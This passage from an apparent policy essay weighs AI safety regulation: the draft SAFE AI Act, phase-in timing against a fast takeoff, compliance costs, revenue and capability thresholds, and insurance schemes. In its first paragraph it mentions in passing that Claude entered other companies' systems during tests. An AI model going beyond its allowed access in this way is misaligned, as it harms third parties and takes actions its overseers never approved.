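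- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would do the most. It would put government evaluators inside labs and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties, such as the companies whose systems Claude entered during tests. That would move part of *s* into *r*.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Porter and Kramer recommended phase-in periods so that companies could adapt at reasonable cost, and in most industries 18 months would be quick. But in the scenario behind Gan's model, the whole takeoff lasts 18 months. If events moved that fast, the Act's limits on speed would not take effect until the race was over.

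### Would such rules protect the leading labs?

Audits and reports that cost $10 million a year would take a tenth of the revenue of a company earning $100 million, but at most 0.1% for a company earning tens of billions. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) raises the concern that such costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. It also reports that 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass safety laws without shielding the leading companies from competition. The administration has made a similar complaint about efforts to keep competitors out.

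Revenue thresholds answer much of the objection about cost. A start-up with $100 million in revenue falls well below the $500 million at which the heaviest duties begin in California and New York. But a lab with rich investors could train a very capable model before it had much revenue. A threshold based on a model's abilities would cover such a lab, but would bring back some of the burden on small companies.

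A speed limit that lets every lab improve its models by the same amount each year would keep the leader ahead by law. A ceiling on capability that rises over time would be fairer to challengers, because it would hold back whichever lab reached it first while the others could keep improving until they caught up. The safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model works this way. Such a rule would take away part of the leading lab's advantage, so the lab's willingness to accept it would be a fair test of its motives.

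Fewer competitors might also make the race less dangerous. In Gan's main calibration, two labs race much more slowly than three. A regulator who cared only about catastrophe might therefore welcome some protection for incumbents, but customers would probably pay higher prices. Porter and Kramer's insistence on strict antitrust policy is a useful check on that. Labs could agree on when to stop training a dangerous model without agreeing on prices.

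Under Trout's insurance scheme, a single mutual owned by the biggest labs could refuse to cover a newcomer or charge it too much, and a lab that can't buy compulsory insurance can't operate. The government would have to supervise the insurer's terms as well as the labs' safety.
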